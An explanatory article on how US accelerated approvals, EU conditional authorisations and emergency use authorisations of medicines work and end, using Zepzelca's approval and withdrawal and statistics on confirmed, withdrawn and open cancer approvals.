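# Conditional and time-limited drug approvals and how rarely they are withdrawn

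## How conditional and emergency drug approvals work, and how they end

Before selling a new medicine, a company must usually convince a regulator that the medicine works and that its benefits outweigh its harms. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the evidence and the European Commission makes the final decision. The evidence comes from clinical trials. For a fatal disease, these can take years because researchers testing whether a drug prolongs life have to wait until enough patients have died to compare one group with another.

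Conditional and emergency approvals let patients have a drug while important evidence is still missing. In most cases the company that holds the approval, called the sponsor, commits to supplying that evidence later. Whether the drug stays on sale if the evidence is late, missing or negative depends on the legal form of the permission. The main schemes have similar purposes but differ a good deal on this.

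### Why regulators approve early

The American programme grew out of the AIDS epidemic. The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 required companies to prove a drug's effectiveness in well-controlled trials before selling it in the United States. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) describes how those standards delayed treatments for people with HIV, many of whom were dying. In 1992 the FDA responded with rules for accelerated approval, which let it judge an HIV drug on laboratory measures, such as the count of the immune cells that the virus destroys, and ask for evidence about illness and survival afterwards. Cancer drugs later became a large part of the programme, and companies now commonly use it for rare diseases too.

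A cell count of this kind is a surrogate endpoint, meaning a measure that stands in for what patients care about. The usual example in cancer is tumour shrinkage, which doctors can see on a scan long before they can tell whether the patient will live longer. But shrinkage does not guarantee longer life, because the tumour may soon grow back or the drug's side effects may cancel the gain. As Kaltenboeck and colleagues explain, a good surrogate has to predict how the outcome changes after treatment. A correlation between surrogate and outcome in untreated patients is not enough. Some surrogates have a long record of predicting this change. For instance, FDA accepts a fall in LDL cholesterol as a sign of fewer heart attacks and strokes, and will grant an ordinary approval on that basis. Accelerated approval is mainly for drugs whose surrogate lacks such a record.

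After approval, the sponsor must complete a confirmatory trial to show that the expected benefit is real. If FDA approved a cancer drug because tumours shrank, the trial might randomly assign several hundred people to the new drug or to existing chemotherapy and compare how long patients in each group live.

Regulators approve a drug for a particular disease and patient group, called an indication, and one drug can have many. Merck's cancer drug Keytruda lost its indication for certain patients with small cell lung cancer in March 2021 and one for stomach cancer in February 2022, according to *Withdrawn*, the FDA's list of withdrawn cancer indications. Keytruda stayed on the market for other cancers. A "withdrawn" approval therefore often means that one use has been removed from the drug's label, while the drug is still sold.

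Some drugs approved early will inevitably turn out not to help. Regulators limit the harm by reserving early approval for severe conditions with few good treatments, where waiting also does harm. Even so, the case for early approval depends on someone finding out which drugs work and taking action on those that do not.

### Accelerated approval in the United States

To grant an accelerated approval, FDA must find that the drug treats a serious condition, that it offers a meaningful advantage over available treatments, and that it has an effect on a surrogate endpoint or early clinical measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The sponsor must still prove that effect to the normal standard, but FDA accepts without full proof that the effect is likely to help patients live longer or better.

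After approval, the sponsor must carry out the confirmatory trial. FDA's *Approval Package for Application Number 213702Orig1s000* (2020) includes the approval letter for the lung cancer drug Zepzelca, which sets out these terms. FDA required the company to carry out its confirmatory work "with due diligence" and to report on progress each year. It also warned that it "may" withdraw the approval, after a hearing, if the trial failed to verify the benefit or the company did not pursue it diligently. The letter gives final-report dates for six pieces of research but no date on which the approval ends.

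An accelerated approval has no end date and lasts until someone ends it. A missed deadline gives FDA a reason to act but does not automatically change the drug's legal status. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA) of December 2022 gave FDA stronger powers over trials and a faster procedure for withdrawing approvals, but it did not add an end date.

### Conditional marketing authorisation in the European Union

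The European scheme dates from a Commission regulation of 2006. It covers drugs for seriously debilitating or life-threatening diseases, drugs for recognised public health emergencies, and "orphan" drugs, which treat rare diseases. The regulation sets four tests, which PPRI's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, an entry in the glossary of a network of public bodies that deal with medicine prices, reproduces:

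- the balance of benefits and risks is positive;
- the company is likely to be able to provide comprehensive clinical data later;
- the drug meets an unmet medical need;
- the benefit to public health of having the drug immediately outweighs the risk of the missing data.

Under EMA's 2016 guideline on implementing the regulation, the clinical data may be incomplete, but laboratory and manufacturing data must be complete from the start except in an emergency. The clinical trials may be smaller or shorter than usual, or may rely on an intermediate endpoint such as tumour response, which serves the same purpose as a surrogate in the American scheme. EMA adds that a company with a fully validated surrogate might be able to get an ordinary authorisation instead.

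The second test, which has no exact counterpart in the original American rules, requires the regulator to judge before approval whether the company will be able to complete the evidence. Approval can itself make this harder, because once doctors can prescribe a drug, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it. EMA therefore asks applicants to show in advance how they will avoid recruitment problems. The agency's scientific committee may recommend against approval if it cannot expect the studies to finish in reasonable time.

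The sponsor's duties after approval are called specific obligations. These are usually studies to complete or begin, each with a deadline, and the authorisation must state them publicly. The authorisation is valid for one year. To renew it, the sponsor must apply at least six months before it expires and report on how far it has met its obligations. The committee then has 90 days to give an opinion, in which it can propose keeping or changing the obligations and their deadlines.

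A conditional authorisation lasts one year, so the company must apply to renew it and the regulator must review the drug again. PPRI notes that once the company has applied, the authorisation stays valid until the Commission decides, so a slow decision does not take the drug off the market.

### Emergency use authorization in the United States

Congress created emergency use authorization in 2004, when biological and chemical attacks were a main concern, and FDA used it on a much larger scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. It allows the use of an unapproved product, or of an approved one in a new way. The Secretary of Health and Human Services must first declare that an emergency, or a serious threat of one, justifies such authorizations. FDA can then authorize a product if the disease or condition is serious or life-threatening, it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective",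 its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

The emergency standard, that a drug "may be effective," is much lower than the standard for accelerated approval. A company seeking accelerated approval has to prove that its drug has a measurable effect, even if the link between that effect and patients' survival is uncertain. In an emergency, FDA can act on all the available evidence, which may include animal studies or early results from an ongoing trial.

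FDA attaches conditions to each emergency authorization, typically requiring the company to supply information sheets for doctors and patients, keep records and report harmful side effects. The statute imposes no general duty to complete a confirmatory trial, though FDA can ask for further data. A company that wants to keep selling its product after the emergency powers end needs an ordinary approval.

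An emergency authorization is legally temporary, but it lasts until the Secretary terminates the declaration behind it or FDA revokes the authorization. The declaration has no preset end date. FDA can revoke an authorization when the product no longer meets the tests, for example because new data suggest that it does not work.

### The ways an approval can end

The best outcome is conversion, in which the confirmatory evidence is good and the regulator replaces the conditional approval with a full one. The drug stays on sale, and the company's outstanding duty to provide that evidence ends. Fierce Pharma's *In latest twist in Zepzelca saga, Jazz and PharmaMar lung cancer drug* reports that Amgen's Imdelltra, another treatment for small cell lung cancer, received full approval this way in late 2025.

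When the evidence goes against a drug, the sponsor can ask the regulator to remove the approval. This is called voluntary withdrawal, though the request often follows talks in which the regulator has made its view clear. If the sponsor refuses, the regulator can remove the approval by its own decision, which is called revocation. FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto (melphalan flufenamide)* (2024) revoked the approval of a drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The company, Oncopeptides, had appealed against the proposal and argued its case at a meeting with officials, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*.

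Only time-limited approvals can end through non-renewal or expiry. In non-renewal, the regulator decides not to extend the approval. In expiry, the approval ends on a set date without any decision to end it, as when a European sponsor doesn't apply to renew its one-year approval. For the company, the end of an emergency declaration resembles expiry because the authorization ends without any finding against the product, but an official still has to end the declaration.

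FDA's list of withdrawn cancer indications gives a date for each withdrawal but does not show whether the company requested it or the agency insisted on it. The date is the earlier of the effective date in an official notice and the day the label changed, so it can fall well after the company and the agency have agreed on what to do.

The schemes differ most clearly in what happens when one side stays silent.

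| Type of approval | If the sponsor does nothing | If the authorities do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | It continues, though FDA gains grounds to revoke it | It continues |
| Conditional marketing authorisation | It runs out at the end of the year | It continues, provided the sponsor has applied for renewal |
| Emergency use authorization | It continues while the declaration stands | It continues while the declaration stands |

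In the American schemes, a drug keeps its authorisation unless someone acts to end it. To end an accelerated approval against the sponsor's wishes, an official has to open a case, assemble the evidence and answer the company's objections. The European scheme requires the company to apply for renewal every year. This is not demanding for a company that still wants to sell its drug, and once it has applied, delay benefits it there too. None of the three types of approval ends on a fixed date regardless of what the sponsor does, although some schemes in other countries come closer to that.

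### Zepzelca from approval to withdrawal

The approval of Zepzelca (lurbinectedin) for small cell lung cancer shows how these rules work over time. This aggressive cancer often shrinks under platinum-based chemotherapy, then returns in a more resistant form. On 15 June 2020, the FDA gave Zepzelca accelerated approval for adults whose cancer had spread and had grown during or after such chemotherapy. The Spanish company PharmaMar developed the drug, and Jazz Pharmaceuticals held the US sales rights.

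The evidence was a study of 105 patients, all of whom received Zepzelca. Tumours shrank enough to count as a response in 35% of patients, and the typical response lasted 5.3 months (FDA, 2020). Independent reviewers put the response rate at 30%. With no comparison group, the study could not show whether patients lived longer than they would have on another treatment.

FDA wanted a report on survival by February 2021 and suggested that it could come from a trial called ATLANTIS. This was convenient because the trial had already finished by the day of the approval and only the results were outstanding. But Jazz Pharmaceuticals (2020) described a trial of 613 patients in which the experimental group received a lower dose of Zepzelca than the approved one (2.0 milligrams per square metre of body surface instead of 3.2), together with a second drug, doxorubicin. ATLANTIS did not test Zepzelca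 on its own, so its results could provide only limited evidence about the treatment that FDA had approved.

On 3 December 2020, the companies announced that patients on the combination in the trial did not live significantly longer than those on standard chemotherapy. The law firm Foley Hoag petitioned FDA in March 2021 to withdraw the approval, according to FDAnews' *FDA Turns Down Withdrawal Petition for Lung Cancer Drug Approval* (2022). The firm also wanted the label to mention the failed trial during any proceedings.

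FDA refused. It pointed to the difference in dose and argued that when a confirmatory trial misses its goal, "it does not necessarily mean that the drug is not effective". BioSpace's *FDA Keeps Jazz’s SCLC Treatment on the Market Despite Failed Confirmatory Trial* quotes this reply, in which the agency also explained that it reconsiders medical need and available treatments before deciding between withdrawal and another trial. Its position was scientifically reasonable, because a trial of a lower dose in a combination is poor evidence against the full dose alone. But the mismatch already existed in June 2020, when FDA named ATLANTIS as a trial that could confirm the benefit. A positive result might have counted in the drug's favour, even though the negative one did not settle whether it worked.

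Jazz and FDA agreed on two new trials to replace ATLANTIS. One, IMforte, tested Zepzelca at an earlier stage of the disease, in patients whose cancer had not grown after their first chemotherapy. They received it as maintenance treatment alongside the immunotherapy drug Tecentriq. The trial succeeded, and FDA (2025) approved that use on 2 October 2025. The other trial, LAGOON, tested the drug for its original indication. It began in late 2021, after the date by which FDA had first expected an answer.

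PharmaMar enrolled 724 patients in LAGOON at more than 200 sites and randomly assigned them to Zepzelca alone at the approved dose, a lower dose with the chemotherapy drug irinotecan, or a standard chemotherapy that their doctor chose. Jazz Pharmaceuticals (2026) announced on 12 June 2026 that median survival, the time by which half the patients in a group had died, was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone, 10.9 months on the combination and 10.7 months on standard chemotherapy. Neither Zepzelca regimen improved survival significantly over standard chemotherapy.

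The estimated death rate on Zepzelca alone was 19% higher than on chemotherapy, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 4% lower to 48% higher, so the trial is compatible with no difference and does not prove that Zepzelca shortened lives. Zepzelca was also easier to tolerate, with severe treatment-related side effects in 35% of patients on it alone, against 64% on chemotherapy. However, the sponsor had to show a benefit, and it had no evidence of one on survival. The most worrying result came from 114 patients whose cancer had spread to the brain or spinal cord. Their estimated death rate was 79% higher on Zepzelca alone, with a confidence interval that excluded no difference. A subgroup of that size gives only weak support for a firm conclusion. Still, the 2020 indication had not excluded such patients, even though, as Jazz pointed out, LAGOON covered a broader population than the study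 behind the approval.

Jazz also said that the chemotherapy group had done better than past experience would suggest. The company offered this as context for a disappointing result, but it is also a good argument for comparison groups, because anyone who had judged Zepzelca against older survival figures would have overestimated its benefit.

Zepzelca's indication for previously treated small cell lung cancer ended quickly and without a public dispute. On 3 August 2026, Jazz disclosed that it would ask FDA to remove the indication from the label. Targeted Oncology's *Lurbinectedin Second-Line SCLC Indication to Be Withdrawn After LAGOON* (2026) says the plan reflected "alignment with the FDA". *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) gives the official withdrawal date as 30 September 2026. Despite that headline, this was a voluntary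 withdrawal, not a revocation. Zepzelca is still on sale because its maintenance indication was unaffected.

By then Jazz had less to lose than in 2020. Zepzelca's sales rose 60% from a year earlier to $101 million in the first quarter of 2026, and Fierce Pharma attributes the growth mainly to the new maintenance use. Sales for previously treated patients were already falling, partly because of competition. When LAGOON failed, Jazz did not change its financial forecast for the year. The medical argument for patience had also weakened, because Imdelltra now had full approval for previously treated patients.

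The withdrawal came 110 days after the LAGOON announcement, but more than six years after the approval and almost five years and ten months after ATLANTIS failed. *Ongoing*, FDA's list of cancer approvals that still await confirmation, gave 28 February 2021 as the original completion date for Zepzelca's trial, and that date passed without any effect on the approval. Under a European-style annual renewal, FDA would have had to decide whether to keep the approval in mid-2021, about six months after ATLANTIS failed. This might well have changed nothing, given that when the petition made FDA answer much the same question, it decided to keep the drug on the market and wait for another trial.

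## Competing explanations for the small number of withdrawals

Zepzelca's history fits more than one explanation for why withdrawals are rare. Its quick withdrawal after LAGOON suggests that the system removes drugs that don't work, but the long wait after ATLANTIS suggests inertia, or perhaps reasonable caution, since that trial used a lower dose.

People make the same arguments about accelerated approval as a whole. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2022), a review by the US health department's Inspector General (HHS OIG), found that only 13% of the 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021 had ended in withdrawal, with half of those withdrawals since January 2021. People disagree about whether the figure is so low because the drugs are good, because enforcement is weak or because patience is justified.

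### Most of the drugs prove themselves

FDA officials say that withdrawals are few because most drugs pass their confirmatory trials. At a public meeting in March 2022, they counted only drug approvals at least ten years old, to allow time for an outcome. Their slides, in the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Accelerated Approval Program 30 Years On* (2022), show that 80% had converted to full approval, 14% had ended in withdrawal and 6% were still open. There are good reasons for some of the open cases. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Argues Very Few Accelerated Approvals Remain On Market Without Confirmation* quotes FDA's Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay on antibiotics for inhaled anthrax, "where the lack of confirmatory clinical trial is a good thing". Such a trial would need people who had been exposed to anthrax.

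FDA's cancer centre also points to faster access, saying in *Project Confirm* that patients got life-saving cancer drugs a median of 3.1 years earlier than they otherwise would have. Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA's Pazdur Challenges Attack on Accelerated Approval Program* quotes Richard Pazdur, who directed the centre, complaining about critics: "If you just look at the problems, you miss the broad gains." Some patient advocates agree, including Jeff Allen, who leads Friends of Cancer Research and calls accelerated approval "quite a successful program" in Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty in Accelerated Approval*.

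*Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*, the best-known attempt to measure the program's benefits, estimates that about 911,000 US cancer patients gained a total of 263,000 years of life between 2006 and 2022. The paper discloses that Johnson & Johnson, which sells cancer drugs, paid for the research and carried it out with the research firm Evidera. The researchers included 69 treatments for which survival data existed, some of which companies later withdrew. They used trial results to model how long patients would live on each drug and on the treatment they would otherwise have had, then multiplied the difference by the number of patients who took the drug between its accelerated approval and its full approval.

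The result is about three and a half months per patient, but it varies with the assumptions. *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* (Patterson and colleagues, 2024) gives a range of 148,000 to 368,000 life-years across its scenarios. The method also has the odd feature that a good drug adds more life-years to the programme's total the longer its confirmatory trial takes. FDA's figure of 3.1 years has the same feature, because it matches the median wait for confirmation of a cancer drug's benefit.

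Johnson & Johnson has an obvious interest in the answer, and its head of regulatory policy uses the estimate in *Cancer patients need more time. Accelerated approval helps give them that* to argue against changing the programme. But an independent study also found a substantial gain. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied 90 cancer indications that FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. They estimated that about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, gained a total of 76,000 years of life, or roughly five months each. The two studies cover different periods and patients, so their averages are not strictly comparable, but the company's figure does not look inflated by comparison.

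Naci and colleagues found that three approvals produced 68% of the gain in life-years, while 41 of the 90 indications produced none and four appeared to shorten lives. They assumed no gain where survival data were missing, which may understate the benefit of some drugs. A few excellent drugs can produce a large total gain however long FDA takes to remove the failures. The life-years estimate therefore strongly supports approving drugs early but gives little reason to leave failed drugs on sale.

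Patterson and colleagues, who work at the industry-backed National Pharmaceutical Council, argue for counting patients rather than drugs, because far more people take drugs that later win full approval than drugs that are later withdrawn. Naci and colleagues' figures support this. In their study, 80% of the Medicare patients took a drug for an indication that later won full approval, and 17% took one for an indication that was later withdrawn. However, the share taking a drug for an indication that was later withdrawn was rising, and reached 26% in 2020.

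### Ending an approval takes effort that nobody wants to spend

Critics of the programme point to companies' incentives. Ravi Parikh, a cancer doctor at Emory University, and his colleagues studied prescriptions for 29 cancer indications. Prescribing rose by an average of 23 percentage points after accelerated approval but by only one point after full approval, Precision Medicine Online reports. A company with an accelerated approval therefore already has nearly all the sales it can expect. A successful confirmatory trial would add little, and the company may lose the indication if the trial fails.

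A company would still have reason to hurry if it expected FDA to act against delay. The BMJ's investigation of the programme reported that the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American body that assesses the value of drugs, argued in 2021 that FDA made no "credible threats" to withdraw approvals over missing trials. HHS OIG estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on 18 drugs with overdue trials. Some of those drugs may work, but the spending shows how much revenue sponsors can collect before anyone knows whether they do. The drug makers whom Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed for ICER's 2026 paper admitted that the incentive to delay exists, but insisted that the vast majority of companies act in good faith.

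FDA has its own reasons to delay withdrawing an approval. Revocation can involve a hearing, the production of documents and a meeting of outside advisers. The law called this procedure "expedited" long before the 2022 reforms, but FDA acknowledged in slides from March 2022 that it "in practice is not expedited". Officials must also face patients who believe the drug is helping them. FDA noted in the same slides that many patients believe this even about drugs that showed no benefit in well-designed trials. Leaving the approval in place provokes much less opposition, because patients who gain nothing from a drug usually cannot tell.

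Aaron Kesselheim's group at Harvard has done much of the research behind this criticism. *Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials* (Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim, 2021) traced 18 cancer indications whose confirmatory trials had failed or never finished. By July 2021, companies had withdrawn 11 and FDA had revoked one. Six remained on the label, and FDA had given two of those full approval. One of those two was Avastin for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. FDA based its decision on delayed tumour growth, although patients in the trial neither lived longer nor had a better quality of life.

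The withdrawn indications stayed approved for a median of 1.6 years after the negative trial result. Gyawali and colleagues suggest that public pressure affected some decisions and that the FDA may fear for its reputation if it withdraws too many drugs. They think inaction harms that reputation more. Two-thirds of the indications were eventually removed, which suggests that reluctance delays removal more often than it prevents it. But six of the 11 voluntary withdrawals came in 2021 alone, when public criticism of the programme was intense, so the earlier pace may better reflect what happens when there is little public scrutiny.

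The Harvard group also doubts that full approval is strong evidence of benefit to patients. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined cancer indications approved between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 19 of 46 had shown no improvement in survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials, and results for another seven were not yet available. Of 48 conversions to full approval, 29 rested on surrogate measures. If FDA grants accelerated approval on one surrogate measure and full approval on another, a high conversion rate does not show that patients live longer.

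This drew angry responses, including BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice*. Patterson and colleagues objected more calmly that the researchers had reduced each drug to a yes or a no, and that a "no" meant only that the drug did not significantly beat existing treatment, often in patients who were less ill than those for whom FDA first approved it. That is a fair reply to anyone who concluded that the drugs "don't work". But the conversion rate is still not a good measure of longer life, because Naci and colleagues found evidence of a survival benefit for only 25 of the 51 converted indications in their study. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a benefit. Pazdur regards tumour shrinkage and slower progression as legitimate goals for a confirmatory trial, while Gyawali and colleagues want such trials to measure survival.

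The Inspector General returned to the subject in January 2025, and Pharmacy Times (2025) quotes the conclusion that the confirmatory trial, FDA's main safeguard, "has been limited in execution". The same review, HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), gives limited support to the idea that FDA is careless when it grants approval. It covers 24 drugs and identifies concerns about three, each of which FDA had approved despite doubts among its own reviewers or outside advisers. Two of the three are now off the market.

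### Removal can be the mistake

Others, including Pazdur, think the critics are too quick to equate a failed trial with a useless drug. Pazdur defends FDA on the grounds that most drugs succeed and some apparent failures deserve another chance. A failed trial, he said, "does not necessarily mean a failed drug". In Pink Sheet's *Pazdur On Accelerated Approval*, he also concedes that FDA should do more to explain to the public why it sometimes leaves such drugs on sale.

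A trial can miss a real benefit in several ways. It may enrol too few patients to detect a modest effect, or include many whose tumours lack the feature that the drug targets. Researchers often let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which is humane, but if the drug works, those patients live longer too and the difference between the groups shrinks. Sponsors also tend to run confirmatory trials at an earlier stage of the disease, where recruitment is easier, but a negative result at one stage does not rule out a benefit at another.

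Some drugs have won FDA approval despite failing a confirmatory trial. Gefitinib, a lung cancer drug, lost its accelerated approval after three trials failed to confirm a benefit, but FDA later approved it for patients whose tumours carry mutations in a gene called EGFR. Gemtuzumab, for acute myeloid leukaemia, returned at a lower dose and on a new schedule. FDA never removed the melanoma indication for Opdivo. The required trial showed no improvement in survival, but the agency granted full approval based on other trials. Gyawali and colleagues count all three among their 18 failures. The first two cases also support withdrawal, because the original approvals were too broad or used the wrong dose, and withdrawal did not stop either drug from returning once researchers had worked out how to use it.

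An unfinished trial is weaker evidence against a drug than a failed trial, especially in rare diseases. Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder that weakens the heart, affects fewer than 150 living Americans, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. In September 2025, the FDA granted accelerated approval to Forzinity, the first drug for the disease. The drug's small developer had planned to fund the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher that came with approval and entitles its holder to faster FDA review of another drug. In such a case, approval may have to come before the confirmatory trial because it funds the trial.

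Another possible explanation is the harm to patients if a withdrawal is a mistake. Losing a drug that might work is a modest harm to a patient who has other treatments, but for a patient who has none, it may be the last chance. Gregory Meyer of Premier Research, a firm that helps companies run trials, said parents whose children have fatal diseases "want anything that they can get right now." Families of boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, have also argued that improvements outside a trial's main measure matter to them. FDA accepts part of this reasoning and weighs medical need when it decides whether to keep a "dangling" approval, meaning one whose confirmatory trial failed.

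Everyone Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed, including patient groups, rejected a more radical policy that would let companies sell drugs after showing only that they are safe. Although this would give desperate patients the earliest access, insurers might not have to pay for the drugs, so only the rich could get them, and companies would have little reason to find out whether they worked.

Leaving a drug on sale while waiting for more evidence can also harm patients. FDA approved Ocaliva for a chronic liver disease in 2016. By 2024 its confirmatory trial had failed to show fewer deaths or liver transplants, although patients on the drug had done better than untreated patients outside the trial. Some patients had also suffered serious liver injuries. FDA refused full approval but left Ocaliva on sale while it considered more data. In 2025 FDA found further safety problems, and the company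 withdrew the drug at its request. Waiting had seemed reasonable because the evidence was ambiguous and patients had few options, but it exposed some patients to serious risk.

### What would settle the disagreement

These explanations can each be true of different drugs. They do, however, lead to different expectations on five points of fact.

The outcomes of older approvals would support the FDA's account if most ended either in proof that patients live longer or better, or in prompt withdrawal. They would support the critics if many drugs were converted to full approval on surrogate measures alone, or if many failed drugs stayed on the market for years. They would support those who warn against hasty removal if many withdrawn drugs later won approval for the same patients at the same dose. Gefitinib and gemtuzumab were approved again after withdrawal, but not for the same patients at the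 same dose.

If confirmatory trials are late mainly because diseases are rare and recruitment is slow, lateness is a poor reason to remove a drug. The critics' argument about incentives is stronger if delays are longest for drugs with high sales and weak evidence. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'* (2025) describes a study in which cancer drugs with clear benefits won full approval faster. This lends some support to the critics' argument, but trials of weak drugs would tend to be late even if every company did its best, because small effects take larger and longer trials to detect. A better test would compare similar trials run by companies with more and less to lose. If most trials finished close to schedule, that would support FDA's account.

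Withdrawals may be rare because revoking an approval is hard. Companies have formally contested only three of FDA's proposals to withdraw an accelerated approval. That could mean that companies usually comply when FDA asks, as the agency's defenders would expect, or that officials avoid starting cases they would have to fight. If withdrawals of failed drugs rose sharply under the faster procedure of 2022 but the number of failed trials did not, that would suggest officials had been avoiding such cases. If hearings regularly uncovered evidence that changed FDA's mind, the older, slower procedure would be protecting useful drugs.

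Critics would expect failed and untested drugs to leave the market sooner where approvals expire. If they leave at the same rate, the lack of a deadline is not the main reason withdrawals are rare. A high renewal rate would be harder to interpret, since a regulator might renew because the drugs are good or because refusing is unpleasant. Telling these apart would require checking how the renewed drugs performed in later trials. If expiry removed drugs that later proved effective, that would support giving drugs more time before withdrawing them.

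If doctors stop prescribing a drug soon after its trial fails, leaving the approval in place does little harm, and FDA's record is better than the withdrawal figures suggest. Continued prescribing would make the critics' complaint more serious, unless only patients with no alternative were getting the drug, since the case for delaying withdrawal is strongest for them. There is some reason to doubt that doctors stop on their own. Gyawali and colleagues found that in May 2021 the main American cancer treatment guidelines still recommended Avastin for breast cancer, almost ten years after FDA had revoked that approval.

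## How many approvals are confirmed, withdrawn or left open

In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025), Tibau, Hwang and colleagues from Kesselheim's group at Harvard followed 166 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By the end of August 2024, 102 of them (61%) had converted to full approval, 30 (18%) had been withdrawn and 34 (20%) were still open. Conversion took a median of 3.10 years and withdrawal 3.82 years.

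The 18% is a minimum because some of the 34 open approvals may still be withdrawn. Of the 132 approvals that had reached an outcome, 30 (23%) were withdrawn. The eventual rate will be about 23% if the open approvals turn out like the others, but they may turn out somewhat worse, since Tibau and colleagues also found that drugs with weaker results took longer to receive full approval. If all 34 were withdrawn, the rate would reach 39%.

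Tibau and colleagues calculated the median times without the approvals that were still open, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. An approval that has been open for eight years affects neither median until it ends, and then it adds a wait of at least eight years.

FDA's list of converted cancer approvals, *Verified Clinical Benefit*, has 20 entries dated between September 2024 and July 2026. Fifteen are for indications that FDA first approved by the end of 2022, the period that Tibau and colleagues studied. By FDA's dates, those 15 took a median of 5.6 years to convert, compared with 3.1 years for the 102 that converted earlier. The longest wait was for a use of Opdivo in Hodgkin lymphoma, which got accelerated approval in May 2016 and full approval in March 2026.

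Five more indications from the same period have been withdrawn since August 2024. If Tibau and colleagues counted indications as FDA does, there are now 117 conversions and 35 withdrawals among the approvals they studied, and withdrawals are still 23% of the resolved cases. The withdrawal rate has therefore changed less than the waiting times. The 23% may be slightly too low, because FDA sometimes lists a combination of two drugs twice, so that Opdivo and Yervoy for liver cancer, for example, counts as two conversions.

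### Approvals for all diseases

In *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022) used FDA's public records to count accelerated approvals across all diseases. They work for Amgen, which sells drugs approved through the programme, and they argue that the programme is largely successful. By the end of 2021, 139 of the 278 accelerated approvals (50%) had converted to full approval, 32 (12%) had been withdrawn and 107 (38%) were still open. Withdrawals made up 19% of the resolved cases.

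The totals combine old approvals, nearly all of which have reached an outcome, with recent ones that mostly have not. Their figures by decade of approval are more informative:

| Approved in | Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Open | Withdrawn as share of resolved | Median years to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | 52 | 44 | 6 | 2 | 12% | 10.4 |
| 2002–2011 | 59 | 44 | 12 | 3 | 21% | 9.7 |
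| 2012–2021 | 167 | 51 | 14 | 102 | 22% | 3.5 |

The withdrawal rate in the first decade was probably low partly because of the kinds of drugs approved. Drugs for infectious diseases, mainly HIV, made up 65% of accelerated approvals in the programme's first ten years, while cancer drugs made up 83% in the most recent ten. The success rate from the first decade is therefore a poor guide to how today's cancer drugs will do.

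Beakes-Read and colleagues call the fall in the time to withdrawal, from about ten years to 3.5, a "significant improvement". The comparison makes the latest decade look better than it was, because slow withdrawals had not happened yet. By December 2021, even a drug approved in early 2016 had been on the market for less than six years. Several slow withdrawals have happened since, including that of Imbruvica's indication for mantle cell lymphoma in May 2023, nine and a half years after approval. Even so, the median for cancer drugs approved between 2012 and 2021 is only about 3.8 years, according to FDA's records of withdrawals up to September 2026. This figure could rise again as more cases end, but most of the improvement looks real.

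Of the 107 open approvals, 77 were less than 3.2 years old, the median time to conversion, so it would be unreasonable to call them late. Beakes-Read and colleagues classed 22 of the other 30 as on time, but 12 of these were on time only by revised deadlines. Of the remaining eight, five were "dangling" because their trials had not confirmed a benefit, and three had missed even their revised deadlines. Two of the 107 dated from the programme's first decade, so they had gone at least 20 years without a final decision.

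New approvals keep adding to the open group. FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 approvals through 30 June 2025, 55 more than at the end of 2021. Each new approval enters the denominator of the overall withdrawal rate immediately, but any withdrawal comes later, so a burst of approvals lowers the rate even if drugs fail as often as before.

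### When the withdrawals happened

Withdrawals of cancer indications have been very uneven over time. FDA's list of these withdrawals had 31 entries in May 2026. The earliest is from November 2011, almost 19 years after the programme began. There were five more by October 2013, then none for over six years. The remaining 25 came between February 2020 and November 2024, including seven in 2021 and seven in 2022.

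Part of the increase was predictable, because FDA granted far more accelerated approvals after 2012 and some of those drugs were bound to fail. But this does not explain the six years without withdrawals, or why some of the approvals withdrawn later were so old. Istodax lost its indication for a type of lymphoma in 2021 after ten years, and Marqibo, a leukaemia drug, lost its approval in 2022 after nearly ten. The increase also coincided with FDA's public review of failed cancer approvals in 2021. This fits the critics' view that the number of withdrawals depends on how hard FDA looks for failed drugs, as well as on how many drugs fail.

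After November 2024, there was another gap in withdrawals, this one lasting 17 months. BioCentury's *FDA's April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026) identified Xpovio as the first cancer drug since 2024 to lose an accelerated approval. Two Tazverik indications were withdrawn in June 2026 and the Zepzelca indication in September. These four bring the total from 31 to at least 35 withdrawals. BioCentury counted 124 conversions in May, and FDA has since added one for the cancer drug Retevmo, making 125.

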